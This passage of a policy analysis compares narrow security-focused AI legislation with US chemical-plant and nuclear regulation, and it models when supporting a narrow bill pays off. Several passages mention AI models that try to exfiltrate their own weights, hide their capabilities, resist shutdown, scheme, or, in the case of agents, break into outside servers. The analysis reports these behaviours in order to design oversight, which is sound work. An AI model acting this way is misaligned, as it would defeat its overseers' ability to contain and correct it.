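These laws still keep much confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and, starting in 2027, will publish only anonymous, combined information about them. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule, with yearly reports to Congress and the president from 2028. It also lets developers publish documents without trade secrets or material that could endanger national security, but they must explain each omission and give Commerce the complete version. A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons can delay its public report until the first ordinary release.

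### Why societal harms are missing

Neither SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk nor the FRONTIER Act's covers a hiring tool that rejects thousands of qualified applicants because of their race, software that puts a million people out of work, or a chatbot that encourages children one at a time to harm themselves. The reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order also left out these harms. But SB 53 does not rely on defense powers as that duty did, so security framing cannot be the only cause of the omission.

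The simplest explanation for these laws' narrow scope is that the drafters wanted to prevent catastrophes. A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in a single incident excludes harms that build up across many separate decisions, however serious they are in total. The computing threshold also excludes most hiring software, as it does in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. It makes sense to regulate such software by its use.

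Legislatures often address harms such as discrimination in separate laws or provisions. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that California has its own laws on chatbots and deepfakes. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, under an amendment to its civil-rights law that took effect in January 2026. The EU regulates hiring software in a part of the AI Act separate from its rules for frontier models. A legislature that leaves discrimination out of a frontier law may therefore have covered it elsewhere. Congress has passed no comparable general law on AI in hiring, so a federal frontier law that omitted discrimination would leave more of the problem to older civil-rights statutes and the states.

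Advocates divide the subject in much the same way. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate's leaders for AI legislation with binding standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The coalition described additional protections for children using chatbots as worthwhile but outside the minimum for a frontier law. If groups that campaign for children and consumers accept that division, drafters are under little pressure to cover both subjects in one law.

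Lawmakers could address catastrophic risks and societal harms in the same law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed a bill that would require AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* also lists frontier models, high-risk systems and effects on jobs among the terms the bill defines. EU law already has a broad definition of systemic risk. Security framing may still narrow the scope further, as it seems to have done when Britain removed bias from its institute's work, but lawmakers who focus on catastrophe leave out most societal harms even without that framing.

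### State powers and the politics of each legislature

California could hardly have written SB 53 as a national-security measure, because states have no export-control system or foreign-intelligence agency and cannot classify a test to keep it from the public. Requiring companies to publish their plans is relatively cheap for a state because it doesn't need its own laboratory. Some of the openness in state law may therefore come from states' limited powers and budgets. The FRONTIER Act is better evidence because Congress has security powers, yet the sponsors chose a civilian department and public rules.

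The cases also differ politically. Democrats control the legislatures in California, New York and Illinois, and the EU wrote its rules for general-purpose models soon after ChatGPT appeared, when even OpenAI was calling for licenses. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how far opinion has moved since then, and the federal government now opposes state attempts to regulate frontier AI. But party control doesn't explain well why a law covers loss of control, since the FRONTIER Act covers it and has a Republican lead sponsor in a Republican House.

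Industry opposition changed the state laws, mostly by weakening what companies must do. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after heavy lobbying, and its successor, SB 53, has no such requirement. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill. In New York, Hochul negotiated the RAISE Act's maximum penalties down from $30 million to $3 million, and the final law dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

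The earlier versions in both states already focused on mass casualties, weapons and models acting with little human oversight, and none listed discrimination as a critical harm. Opposition therefore explains why the duties are weak much better than it explains why societal harms are missing. Sponsors may have left those harms out because they expected defeat, but both states kept loss of control despite the same lobbying.

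## Chemical plant security rules, 2006 to 2023

The AI measures are too recent to show whether a narrow security rule grows broader once it is in force. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a set of American rules for chemical plants, have a longer history. They began as a short provision in a spending bill in October 2006 and lapsed in July 2023. In that time Congress added protections for whistleblowers and for stricter state laws. But it never let officials require a plant to use safer chemicals, and it never extended the rules to water-treatment plants, some of which hold the same chemicals.

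### A page and a half in a spending bill

After the attacks of September 2001, officials worried that terrorists might blow up a chemical tank near a town or steal the ingredients for a weapon. Congress debated the problem for five years without passing a law. The Federal Bar Association (2008) traced the eventual deal to the 2006 elections, when members feared criticism for inaction and control of Congress might change. Members and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agreed on a page and a half of text, which became section 550 of the department's yearly appropriations act. Congress can hardly avoid passing that act, as with the annual defense bill.

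Section 550 required DHS to issue regulations within six months, and the authority it gave DHS was set to expire after three years. It exempted public water systems, wastewater plants, sites under a separate maritime security law, military and Energy Department sites, and sites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversaw. In 2011 a DHS official estimated that about 6,000 of the exempt water and wastewater plants would have met the program's threshold.

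### From chemical list to security plan

The rule took effect in June 2007 and worked in stages:

1. DHS listed 322 "chemicals of interest" that terrorists might release on site, steal, or sabotage, and set a threshold quantity for each.
2. Any site holding more than the threshold had to report it to DHS.
3. If the report suggested a high risk, the site had to assess its own vulnerability to attack.
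4. DHS placed each high-risk site in one of four tiers, with the strictest requirements for tier 1.
5. The site wrote a security plan to meet standards on matters such as fencing, background checks and incident reporting.
6. Inspectors visited before DHS approved the plan, and later checked that the site had carried it out. DHS could fine a site that did not comply and eventually shut it down.

The thresholds largely decided who was covered. For instance, DHS set the propane threshold at 60,000 pounds to leave out most restaurants and farms. According to the Congressional Research Service's December 2014 report *Chemical Facility Security*, more than 36,000 sites had reported by then, and DHS rated about 3,700 of them high-risk.

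The program ended up guarding mostly against theft. In 2007, DHS expected an on-site chemical release to be the main danger at 62% of the regulated sites. By 2012 the share was 13%, and theft or diversion was the main danger at the other 87%. Toxic releases into neighborhoods, which residents have most reason to fear, were a small part of the program's work.

### Why DHS could not require safer chemicals

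Under section 550, the Secretary could reject a plan that failed the standards, but not "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure" (Congress, *Authorizing Statute for the Chemical Facility Anti-terrorism Standards Regulations*). A reasonable argument for such a clause is that the program covered universities as well as refineries. In *Chemical Facility Security*, an earlier report for Congress, Shea (2010) explains that a performance standard might require a site to secure its perimeter, while a prescriptive one would specify the height and type of fence.

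A company can protect people from a tank of poison by guarding the tank or by keeping less poison in it. Engineers call the second approach "inherently safer technology", which also includes using less dangerous substitutes. Inspectors could object that a tank was badly guarded, but the Congressional Research Service concluded that the same clause prevented DHS from requiring a site to adopt inherently safer technology or even to consider it.

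Supporters of a mandate argued that a smaller stock of hazardous chemicals gives terrorists less reason to attack and does less harm if they succeed. Industry opponents replied that these methods were meant for safety, not security, and that plant engineers already used them. They also doubted that the government had the expertise to judge a company's processes. In a 2011 industry survey, 66.4% of respondents that had assessed alternatives found them technically infeasible. Companies had a reason to give that answer, but the National Academies also found that the industry had no common method for identifying safer processes, so a mandate would have been hard to apply even if companies had cooperated.

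The distinction between safety and security gave companies that disliked the mandate a principled reason to keep it out of a security law, so the security framing and the companies' opposition reinforced each other.

The rule encouraged safer practice indirectly, because a site that cut its chemical stock could move to a lower tier or leave the program. By December 2014 more than 3,000 sites had removed or reduced their chemicals of interest and no longer counted as high-risk. DHS cited the fall in the number of regulated sites as evidence of success, though the Congressional Research Service noted that mistaken filings and ordinary business decisions could explain part of the fall.

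### What residents and firefighters could learn

DHS created a category called Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information for the assessments, the plans and related records. DHS exempted these records from freedom-of-information laws, decided who could see them, and could fine anyone who disclosed them. In enforcement proceedings, section 550 required that they be treated "as if the information were classified material". Only the Secretary could sue to enforce the law. A resident therefore could not read the security plan of the plant next door or sue the plant for ignoring it.

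Residents might still have learned which chemicals a plant stored, but not how well the company guarded them. A 1986 act requires certain sites to report their chemical inventories to state and local planners and the fire department, and the secrecy rules did not cover information that companies produced under such laws.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found gaps even in what emergency workers knew. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reported that more than 200 of the program's chemicals might fall outside the inventory requirements. DHS had an online system meant to provide the missing information, but officials from 13 of 15 local emergency planning committees told GAO they could not see the program's data there. The sample was small and not random, though the 15 committees' areas contained 373 high-risk sites.

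Companies marked their own documents, and the law had no penalty for marking too much. The aftermath of an explosion at a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, on 28 August 2008 showed what that can lead to. The explosion killed two workers, and emergency officials told some 40,000 residents to take shelter, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2009). A tank for methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, stood about 80 feet away. Bayer's plant came under the maritime security law rather than CFATS, but section 550 borrowed the maritime law's information protections.

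The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates such accidents, asked Bayer about its stock of the chemical and about alternatives. Some managers at first thought the maritime law would let them refuse to answer, then decided it could at least stop the board from discussing the answers in public. According to Stupak's *Opening Statement* (2009) at the hearing, company lawyers advised a "liberal" use of the security label, and staff marked thousands of pages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident* reported that the board canceled a public briefing while it examined Bayer's security claims. Bayer denied having asked for the cancellation.

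In *Statement of William B. Buckner*, Bayer's chief executive cited legitimate security concerns but conceded that the company also wanted to avoid public pressure to switch to other technologies. Section 550 kept DHS from requiring safer processes, and a security label could also keep the public from debating them.

### The attempts to widen the law

Congress first amended section 550 at the end of 2007. DHS had claimed broad power to override state rules on chemical security, and the amendment let states set stricter ones unless they actually conflicted with federal law.

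The most ambitious attempt was H.R. 2868, which the House passed in 2009. According to Shea, it would have required safer methods at some sites, let citizens sue to enforce the law, and stopped treating security information as classified in enforcement cases.

| | Section 550 (2006) | House bill (2009) | Act of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to require safer chemicals or processes | No | Yes, in certain cases | No |
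| Water and wastewater plants | Exempt | Covered, under the Environmental Protection Agency | Exempt |
| Sites under the maritime security law | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Explicit protection for whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duration | Three years | Permanent | Four years |

The Obama administration also wanted the power to require safer methods at the two highest tiers, where they were feasible and would improve security. But in December 2010 a Senate committee replaced the House text with a three-year extension and some voluntary programs, and that Congress enacted neither version, although Democrats held both chambers and the presidency. The proposal lacked enough support in the Senate, but the security framing could have accommodated it, since the House and the administration had both accepted safer processes as a security measure.

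Meanwhile, Congress used spending bills to keep the existing text of section 550 in force. In the last months of 2010 it extended the section four times, once by only three days. Such bills were a convenient way to preserve the law, but each deadline left Congress little time to do more than change the expiration date.

An explosion at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, in April 2013 killed 15 people and renewed interest in chemical plant security. The depot held ammonium nitrate, which was on the DHS list, but the company had never reported to DHS. The state knew about the ammonium nitrate from the company's inventory filing. The company had also filed with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose accident program did not cover that chemical. DHS later wrote to more than 3,400 sites in other agencies' records that might have failed to report, and 857 of them then filed or said they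 would.

President Obama set up a working group after the explosion, and in 2014 it asked Congress to make the program permanent and end the exemption for water plants. Congress did neither, but that December it passed an act that renewed the program for four years, protected whistleblowers and let sites in the two lower tiers certify their own security plans. The act also kept the ban on rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure.

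### Slow inspections and GAO's audits

DHS had no chemical security office when Congress passed section 550. DHS had hoped to start inspecting the riskiest sites within 14 months of issuing the rule, but did not begin until February 2010. In November 2011 an internal review found that companies had submitted about 4,200 security plans and DHS had approved none. DHS also found an error in its risk tool and cut the number of sites in the top tier from 219 to 102.

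The Congressional Research Service's report includes GAO's 2013 findings on the program. GAO audited the program again in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) and *Chemical Security* (2021).

| GAO report | Size of the program | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About 3,500 high-risk sites | DHS might need another seven to nine years to review the plans. Its risk scores left out economic damage. |
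| 2015 | About 37,000 sites had reported, about 2,900 high-risk | An estimated 44% of sites with a toxic-release danger misreported how far a harmful cloud could reach. Of 69 inspected sites, 34 had not carried out all their planned measures on time. |
| 2018 | 29,195 sites assessed, 3,500 high-risk | DHS had made 3,553 compliance inspections but did not measure how much they reduced vulnerability. |
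| 2021 | 3,300 regulated sites | Eight other federal programs matched at least half of the 18 security standards. At least 550 sites were also subject to other programs. |

The misreported distances matter most for people living near the plants. DHS did not verify the figures from sites it had classed as low-risk for a toxic release, so it may have missed plants that belonged in the program. It later added checks on the data and sped up its reviews, and by 2015 GAO expected it to clear the remaining plans within a year. The program got better at the job Congress had given it, but after more than a decade GAO could not say how much safer it had made the plants. Another GAO review, reported by HSToday, found that key parts of the program's cybersecurity work had gone more than ten years without an update.

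### Why the rule lapsed

In its fiscal 2021 budget, the Trump administration proposed ending the program's funding, but Congress kept the program going. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it for two years. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked quick passage in the Senate on 26 July, shortly before the Senate's recess, and the program's authority expired two days later.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), Paul's reasons were that the rule burdened businesses, kept new ones out of the market and duplicated other programs. GAO had found duplication, but also gaps where the law exempted sites. In the view of Chemical Facility Security News (2023), a specialist blog, Paul did not really oppose renewal and wanted leverage for an unrelated amendment. But the blog agreed with his complaint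 that the responsible Senate committee had held no hearings on the program, and reported none in that Congress or the one before.

Expiry dates are supposed to make Congress reconsider a law. Congress mostly extended the chemical security law unchanged, until one senator's last-minute objection was enough to end a program that almost the whole House supported. Industry did not cause the lapse. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported that companies worried about it, and the DHS inspector general had found ten years earlier that they valued the program for holding competitors to the same standard.

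About 3,300 high-risk sites no longer had to follow the rule from 28 July, according to a notice from CISA, the DHS agency that ran the program. CISA stopped its inspections and could only encourage companies to keep up their security. An official quoted by the Press Herald said CISA also stopped checking workers for links to extremist groups. It had been running about 300 names a day through databases, the official said.

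### The accident rules beside it

Chemical plants remained subject to accident rules even after the lapse. EPA's Risk Management Program covers accidental releases, and some 12,800 sites had reported to it by 2014. That program, the 1986 inventory law and the Chemical Safety Board all predate section 550, which did not change other federal chemical laws. Congress could write a rule about terrorism knowing that other agencies were already working on accidental leaks and explosions.

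Frontier AI largely lacks such separate federal rules, and state laws like SB 53 fill only part of the gap. An AI security law as narrow as section 550 would therefore leave more uncovered than section 550 did. Separate rules can also leave gaps, as they did at the depot in West.

### Civilian nuclear power

Nuclear power went differently. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel and made almost all technical information about them secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under license, gave them access to much of the secret information, and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for public safety at their plants. People affected by a license could ask for a hearing. The main motives were commercial and diplomatic. President Eisenhower wanted to promote peaceful uses of the atom abroad, officials feared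 that Britain or the Soviet Union would lead in nuclear power, and American companies could not build an industry without access to the secret information.

Congress did not create a separate safety regulator for another twenty years. The commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and by the early 1970s critics, including some of its own experts, doubted that it took reactor safety seriously enough. Long public hearings on emergency cooling systems made those doubts widely known. The 1973 oil crisis then gave the White House and Congress a reason to reorganize the energy agencies. A 1974 law split the commission and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 28 years after the first act and five years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

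Two cases can show what is possible, but not how often it happens. One difference between them may be relevant to AI. Nuclear companies needed Congress to loosen the 1946 act before they could do business, so they had reason to accept licensing and safety rules in return. Chemical companies were already in business in 2006 and could accept a narrow law. AI developers are more like the chemical companies in that respect.

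## Whether a narrow security rule is a cost or an acceptable start

People who want broad rules for frontier AI have to decide whether to support a narrow security bill in the meantime. Such a bill would cover theft, foreign access and weapons-relevant capability, but not misalignment or societal harms. Older security laws offer mixed evidence, since the chemical plant rules stayed narrow until they lapsed, while nuclear power law gained public licensing within eight years. A narrow bill is usually worth supporting if it leaves state laws alone, because rejecting it makes sense only if it would badly hurt the chances of a broader law. A narrow bill that overrides state laws is much harder to defend.

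### What a narrow rule offers now

The most obvious advantage of a narrow rule is that Congress might pass it. Dean Ball and a co-author from the other party argued in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (2026) that the government could take "clear steps" on AI security that both parties would accept. Separate AI bills have a poor record. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

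Americans for Responsible Innovation, which later led the campaign to publish the White House framework, called five provisions of the fiscal 2026 defense law "wins worth celebrating". It had lobbied for section 1513, on the security of AI that the Pentagon buys, and argued that the procurement rules would give vendors a commercial reason to design for security from the start. It also helped keep section 1533, on assessing models, in the final text, and helped shape both chambers' versions of section 1535, which created the steering committee on artificial general intelligence. In its view, these sections create lasting institutions for oversight before the most powerful systems arrive.

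Critics can answer that such provisions pass because they require little of anyone outside the Pentagon. The group's other two choices also do more to spread AI than to restrain it. Section 347 has commanders try commercial AI tools for logistics in two exercises. Section 6602 has intelligence agencies identify systems they can share, though it also requires them to track how well those systems perform. It is fair to call the five provisions a foundation only if later rules add to them.

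A narrow rule could make that easier by providing staff and legal powers that a later law could use. The government now sees unreleased models mostly because developers agree to show them. In May 2026, Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI OVERWATCH Act, asked five senior officials what would happen if a company refused "for financial or political reasons" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). The American AI Security Act would give the NSA compulsory access, so developers could not refuse examinations for hacking and weapons risks. Congress could later tell the same examiners to look for deception, which is a smaller step than creating a new inspection power.

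Existing staff and access make it easier to expand a narrow security rule later, but they don't create support for doing so. Examiners' skills and loyalties come from the agency that hires them. An NSA team that has spent five years on hacking tests may be a poor choice to judge whether a model schemes, and its managers may resist work that takes people away from those tests.

### Agencies that both test and deploy

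A rule run by defense agencies also strengthens organizations that want to use AI quickly. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that this lowers the standard of safety. They start from safety engineering's distinction between a society's risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk it will put up with, and a risk threshold, which is the measured level above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, who helped found the field, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West say that elected representatives, regulators and experts settled such limits through broad deliberation, even during the Cold War.

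Nobody has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that developers and AI safety organizations have filled the gap with their own judgments, and that they excuse lower standards by citing a race with China. Older industries express their standards in numbers. At the strictest of four common levels, a protective system may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed, while the loosest allows up to one failure in ten. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable blocked one known technique more than 99% of the time. That rate meets the second-loosest level, or a stricter one if the classifier failed less than once in a thousand attempts. The comparison is rough, because the scale measures failures in real operation and Anthropic was testing a single attack. Still, the June executive order calls for a score on hacking but sets no limit on how often a safeguard may fail.

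Their main example of testing that turned into adoption is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defense. The task force tested general capabilities instead of applying the military's established safety procedures, and it ended with a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 memo, which ranked delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, fits the same pattern.

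A supporter of narrow rules could reply that the Pentagon will buy these models anyway, so the realistic alternative is deployment with less testing. That answer works well for rules about the military's own purchases, but less well for a rule like the June order, which gives an intelligence agency a role it would not otherwise have in judging commercial products.

Broader coverage would not satisfy Khlaaf and Myers West either. They are as critical of alignment tests as of capability tests, and in 2025 they dismissed fears about autonomous models as speculative. The Hugging Face breach has since made that part of their argument much weaker. Their point about thresholds still holds, and it also applies to the FRONTIER Act, whose verifiers would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks without a fixed limit. Their main objection is to who sets the standard, and a narrow bill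 could address much of that objection by assigning testing to a civilian agency and stating publicly how much risk is acceptable.

### False assurance

Khlaaf and Myers West also warn that capability tests can give an unsafe system "a veneer of safety". They compare the tests with aircraft certification, in which regulators approve a particular design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and no regulator certifies vehicles in general. Similarly, a good score on a set of general tasks is little evidence that a model can safely help to choose military targets.

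Testing at the wrong time can mislead people too. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argued in May that the White House was concentrating on products about to go on sale while significant risks were emerging inside the laboratories. It cited a METR report that found developers' internal models plausibly had the "means, motive and opportunity" to run without human knowledge or permission. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

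The usual reply is that a partial test is better than none and misleads only people who mistake it for a full one. Some people probably would make that mistake. Small developers already expect customers to prefer models that the government has approved, and few customers will know that the approval covered only hacking. The harm would be greatest if a company relaxed its own checks after passing the government's. No one has shown that this has happened with AI, so the risk of false assurance is a weak reason to oppose testing, though it is a good reason to make officials publish what they did not test.

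### Help against a misaligned model

Some security measures protect against dangers that their sponsors never mention. A company that restricts large outgoing transfers and logs every use of its weight files makes it harder for a spy to steal the weights and for a misaligned model to copy itself to outside computers. Banks raised both cases in his letter, asking how companies should notify the government if China steals a model's weights or if a system "attempts to exfiltrate its own model weights".

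Security against outsiders overlaps only partly with security against a developer's own AI agents. It is designed for attackers who have to break in, but the agents may already have permission to write code and run programs on internal machines. An agent can also attack other companies' servers from the computer where it is already running, without moving its weights.

Developers can also use tests of hacking ability to judge how strong their containment has to be. A model that cannot break into a weakly defended network is unlikely to break out of a well-built test environment, whatever it is trying to do. If a model scores high, it needs stricter isolation even if its developer has found no sign of misalignment. The tests help in this way only if the developer runs them before agents work unsupervised inside the company.

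Even someone who worries only about misalignment should therefore see some value in a narrow rule. How much value it has depends on whether it covers a developer's internal systems and applies during development.

### Loss of control as a security threat

Several advocates want to keep the security frame and include loss of control in it. Banks's March letter about the Pentagon's steering committee concentrated on competition with China, but in May he wrote that there were "unresolved questions" about whether people can keep powerful AI under control, and asked how the government could gain the expertise to test for loss of control as well as hacking. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026), a foreign-policy institute, has also published an article on AI's "crisis of control". Senator Hawley's bill with Senator Blumenthal covers scheming and resistance to shutdown. In *Clueless Capitol Hill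 jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), Hawley described the bill to Raw Story as "pretty modest" and as a way of tracking national-security risks.

The kill switch bill by Representatives Lieu and Moran goes furthest in using security agencies for this purpose. They introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed its breach (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to act, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Secretary. According to news coverage on Lieu's website, the events that could trigger an order include a model's attempt to hide its capabilities or evade shutdown, at least 10 deaths, and at least $100 million in economic damage. The thresholds for deaths and damage are far lower than the 50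 casualties and $1 billion in California's law, and the first trigger requires no harm to anyone.

Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes the most developed argument of this kind. Abiri, a law professor, attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight in order to win the AI race. He says this belief rests on three assumptions:

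- that a lead over rivals will last
- that regulation seriously slows innovation
- that racing ahead makes a country safer on balance

Against the first, Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The Commerce Department's testing center later estimated that American models led a DeepSeek model by about eight months, a longer lead than his figure might suggest but still a short one. On the third, he argues that a state that races to deploy advanced AI may end up with systems it cannot control, and that its rivals may steal or copy them anyway. On this view, national security requires early rules that others can verify.

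Loss of control can be presented as a security threat, but security is also a reason to hurry, and Banks's letter contains both arguments. He wrote that the United States must be first to build AI that outperforms people at AI research, a step he expected could lead to rapid, self-reinforcing progress. If he is right, AI would also be hardest to control at that point. An official who accepted the whole letter would have to decide what to do when a safety test threatened the American lead, and Banks offers no rule for that choice. Naming loss of control in a bill gets the danger examined but does not guarantee that anyone will slow down because of the findings.

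### Whether a narrow rule uses up political attention

Congress has limited time for AI, and members who have voted for an "AI security" bill may feel they have dealt with the subject. The delay could make broader rules harder to pass. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an article from before the 2024 election, describes this problem as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to regulate before it becomes part of the economy, but by the time its dangers are obvious, many companies depend on it and resist new rules. Security language can also help defeat broader rules. The article reports that Meta spent more than $85 million on a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation".

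The record since then gives only limited support to the fear about attention. Americans for Responsible Innovation won its defense provisions in December 2025 and spent much of 2026 pressing for stronger terms in the FRONTIER Act. Hawley and Blumenthal sponsored a bill to protect children from chatbots alongside their bill on testing frontier models. Advocates and individual senators can evidently pursue a security rule and still work on other AI rules. But floor time is scarcer, and congressional leaders control it. A leader who wants to avoid a vote on a broad bill could point to a narrow one that has already passed.

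### Whether it displaces state law

A narrow federal law does more harm if it overrides broader state laws. OpenAI and Google asked for something close to this in March 2025 submissions to the White House, which Abiri quotes. OpenAI proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" on national security and warned that a patchwork of state rules could undermine American leadership. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, in favor of a national framework focused on security. These proposals would replace binding state duties with federal rules that are voluntary or narrow.

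Abiri argues against deregulation, so his argument does not count against every narrow rule. For example, a compulsory NSA review that left California's law in force would add oversight. His evidence is relevant when a bill removes more protection than it adds.

Many Republicans oppose preemption. When Congress considered adding it to the defense bill, 280 state lawmakers from 43 states, including 103 Republicans, signed a letter against it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. At a conference on 1 December 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Under Fiefia's own bill, AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public and report incidents, and could not punish whistleblowers. He withdrew it earlier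 in the year but plans to bring it back, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Preemption could therefore deprive the public of future state laws as well as existing ones.

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied at the same event that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. He gave the example of a company that must verify users' ages under one law while another law restricts the personal data it could use to do so. That conflict is real, but it comes from online safety laws. Most of the duties in state laws on frontier models apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can usually comply with several reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest.

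Uniform rules can still have advantages when they are demanding and well funded. Abiri notes that the median time for reviewing a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months after further changes, as regulators gained resources and worked to fixed timetables. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. EPIC's Alan Butler suggested that, to get uniformity, Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts under ordinary law. Companies would have little reason to complain about the states if the federal standard were that strong, but a narrow security rule is far weaker.

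### A break-even test

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Let B be the value of a broad rule and c the value of a narrow one, measured by the harm that each would prevent. If the narrow rule fails, the broad one has a chance b of passing, so on average rejecting the narrow rule is worth bB. If the narrow rule passes, the public gets c for certain. There is then a chance s that the broad rule follows, which would add the difference between the two, B − c. The narrow rule is the better choice when:

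c + s(B − c) > bB

Suppose that B = 100, b = 0.15 and c = 10. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Rejecting the narrow rule is then worth 15, and passing it is worth 10 + 90s, so passing it is better if s exceeds 5/90, or about 5.6%. Rejecting it is better only if passing it would reduce the chance of a broad rule from 15% to below 5.6%, a cut of almost two-thirds.

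If the narrow rule also displaces state protections worth p, the left side becomes c − p + s(B − c). With p = 10, the narrow rule has no net value of its own, and s must exceed 16.7%. That is higher than the broad rule's original 15% chance, so a narrow rule with that much preemption is worth passing only if it makes a broad rule more likely.

| Change to the illustrative numbers | Chance of a broad rule following (s) must exceed |
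|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| The broad rule is likelier to pass without the narrow one (b = 0.30) | 22.2% |
| The broad rule is very unlikely to pass without it (b = 0.05) | No minimum |
| The narrow rule is worth more (c = 20) | No minimum |
| False assurance cancels the narrow rule's benefit (c = 0) | 15% |
| The narrow rule displaces some state protections (p = 5) | 11.1% |
| The narrow rule displaces more of them (p = 10) | 16.7% |

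This greatly simplified calculation treats the loss of state protections as permanent. If the later broad rule restored them, the last figure would fall from 16.7% to 15%. The calculation also ignores delay, although a broad rule adopted in ten years would prevent less harm than one adopted next year. If the broad rule also overrides state laws, as the FRONTIER Act would, B should be the rule's value minus that loss.

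### Which disagreements concern which term

Advocates who tell Congress to take what it can get are mostly assuming that b is low. The eleven stalled bills support that assumption for the Congress now ending. Democratic control of the next one should raise b, though President Trump can still veto what it passes. A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which also backs the kill switch bill, was more hopeful in Fortune (2026), urging Congress to adopt a federal framework because developers lack clear legal obligations and agencies lack formal direction. Someone who thinks such a framework has a 30% chance should demand much more from a narrow bill than someone who gives it 5%.

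Americans for Responsible Innovation and Khlaaf and Myers West disagree mainly about c. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the Pentagon's assessments to improve how it uses AI, while Khlaaf and Myers West expect weak tests to justify faster deployment, which could make c negative. The value of c also depends on people's priorities. A narrow rule may capture most of what a biosecurity expert wants, so that c is close to B and the chance of expansion hardly matters. For someone concerned about discrimination in hiring, a narrow rule is worth nearly nothing, but so is the FRONTIER Act, which leaves out the same harm. The broad rule that person wants is a different law with its own chance of passing.

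The dispute about political attention concerns s. The older cases do too, because they show whether Congress later widened a narrow law. It widened nuclear law but mostly failed to widen the chemical rules. Under the Collingridge dilemma, both b and s fall as time passes, so the dilemma counts against a narrow rule only if passing one postpones the broad one. Incidents can raise both b and s. Lieu and Moran had a bill on loss of control ready within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and another breach could make broad legislation more likely whether or not a narrow law was already in force.

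Fiefia, Butler and Schruers disagree about p, the loss from preempting state laws. Schruers thinks that inconsistent state laws impose heavy costs, so he would make p small or even negative. Fiefia would make it large and include laws that Utah has yet to pass. Of the four terms, p is the easiest for Congress to change, since Congress can set it to zero by leaving preemption out.

### Drafting choices that lower the cost

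The test compares two fixed bills, but lawmakers can often amend a narrow bill instead of accepting or rejecting it. The most useful amendment would cover loss of control. The drafters could copy Banks's pairing and add a model's attempt to take its own weights wherever the text mentions theft. They should also require examiners to check whether a model hides its abilities or resists shutdown, as the triggers in the kill switch bill suggest. This raises c and requires few extra staff, because the examiners would already be examining the model. Naming loss of control may make the bill harder to pass while the president calls the danger a hoax, so sponsors might do better to describe the behavior without using that phrase.

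Unclassified summaries, like the notices that Congress requires for autonomous weapons, would reduce false assurance. They should state which dangers the examiners looked for, which they did not, and how much risk they were willing to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about missing thresholds would be much easier to resolve if outsiders could see the threshold the government used.

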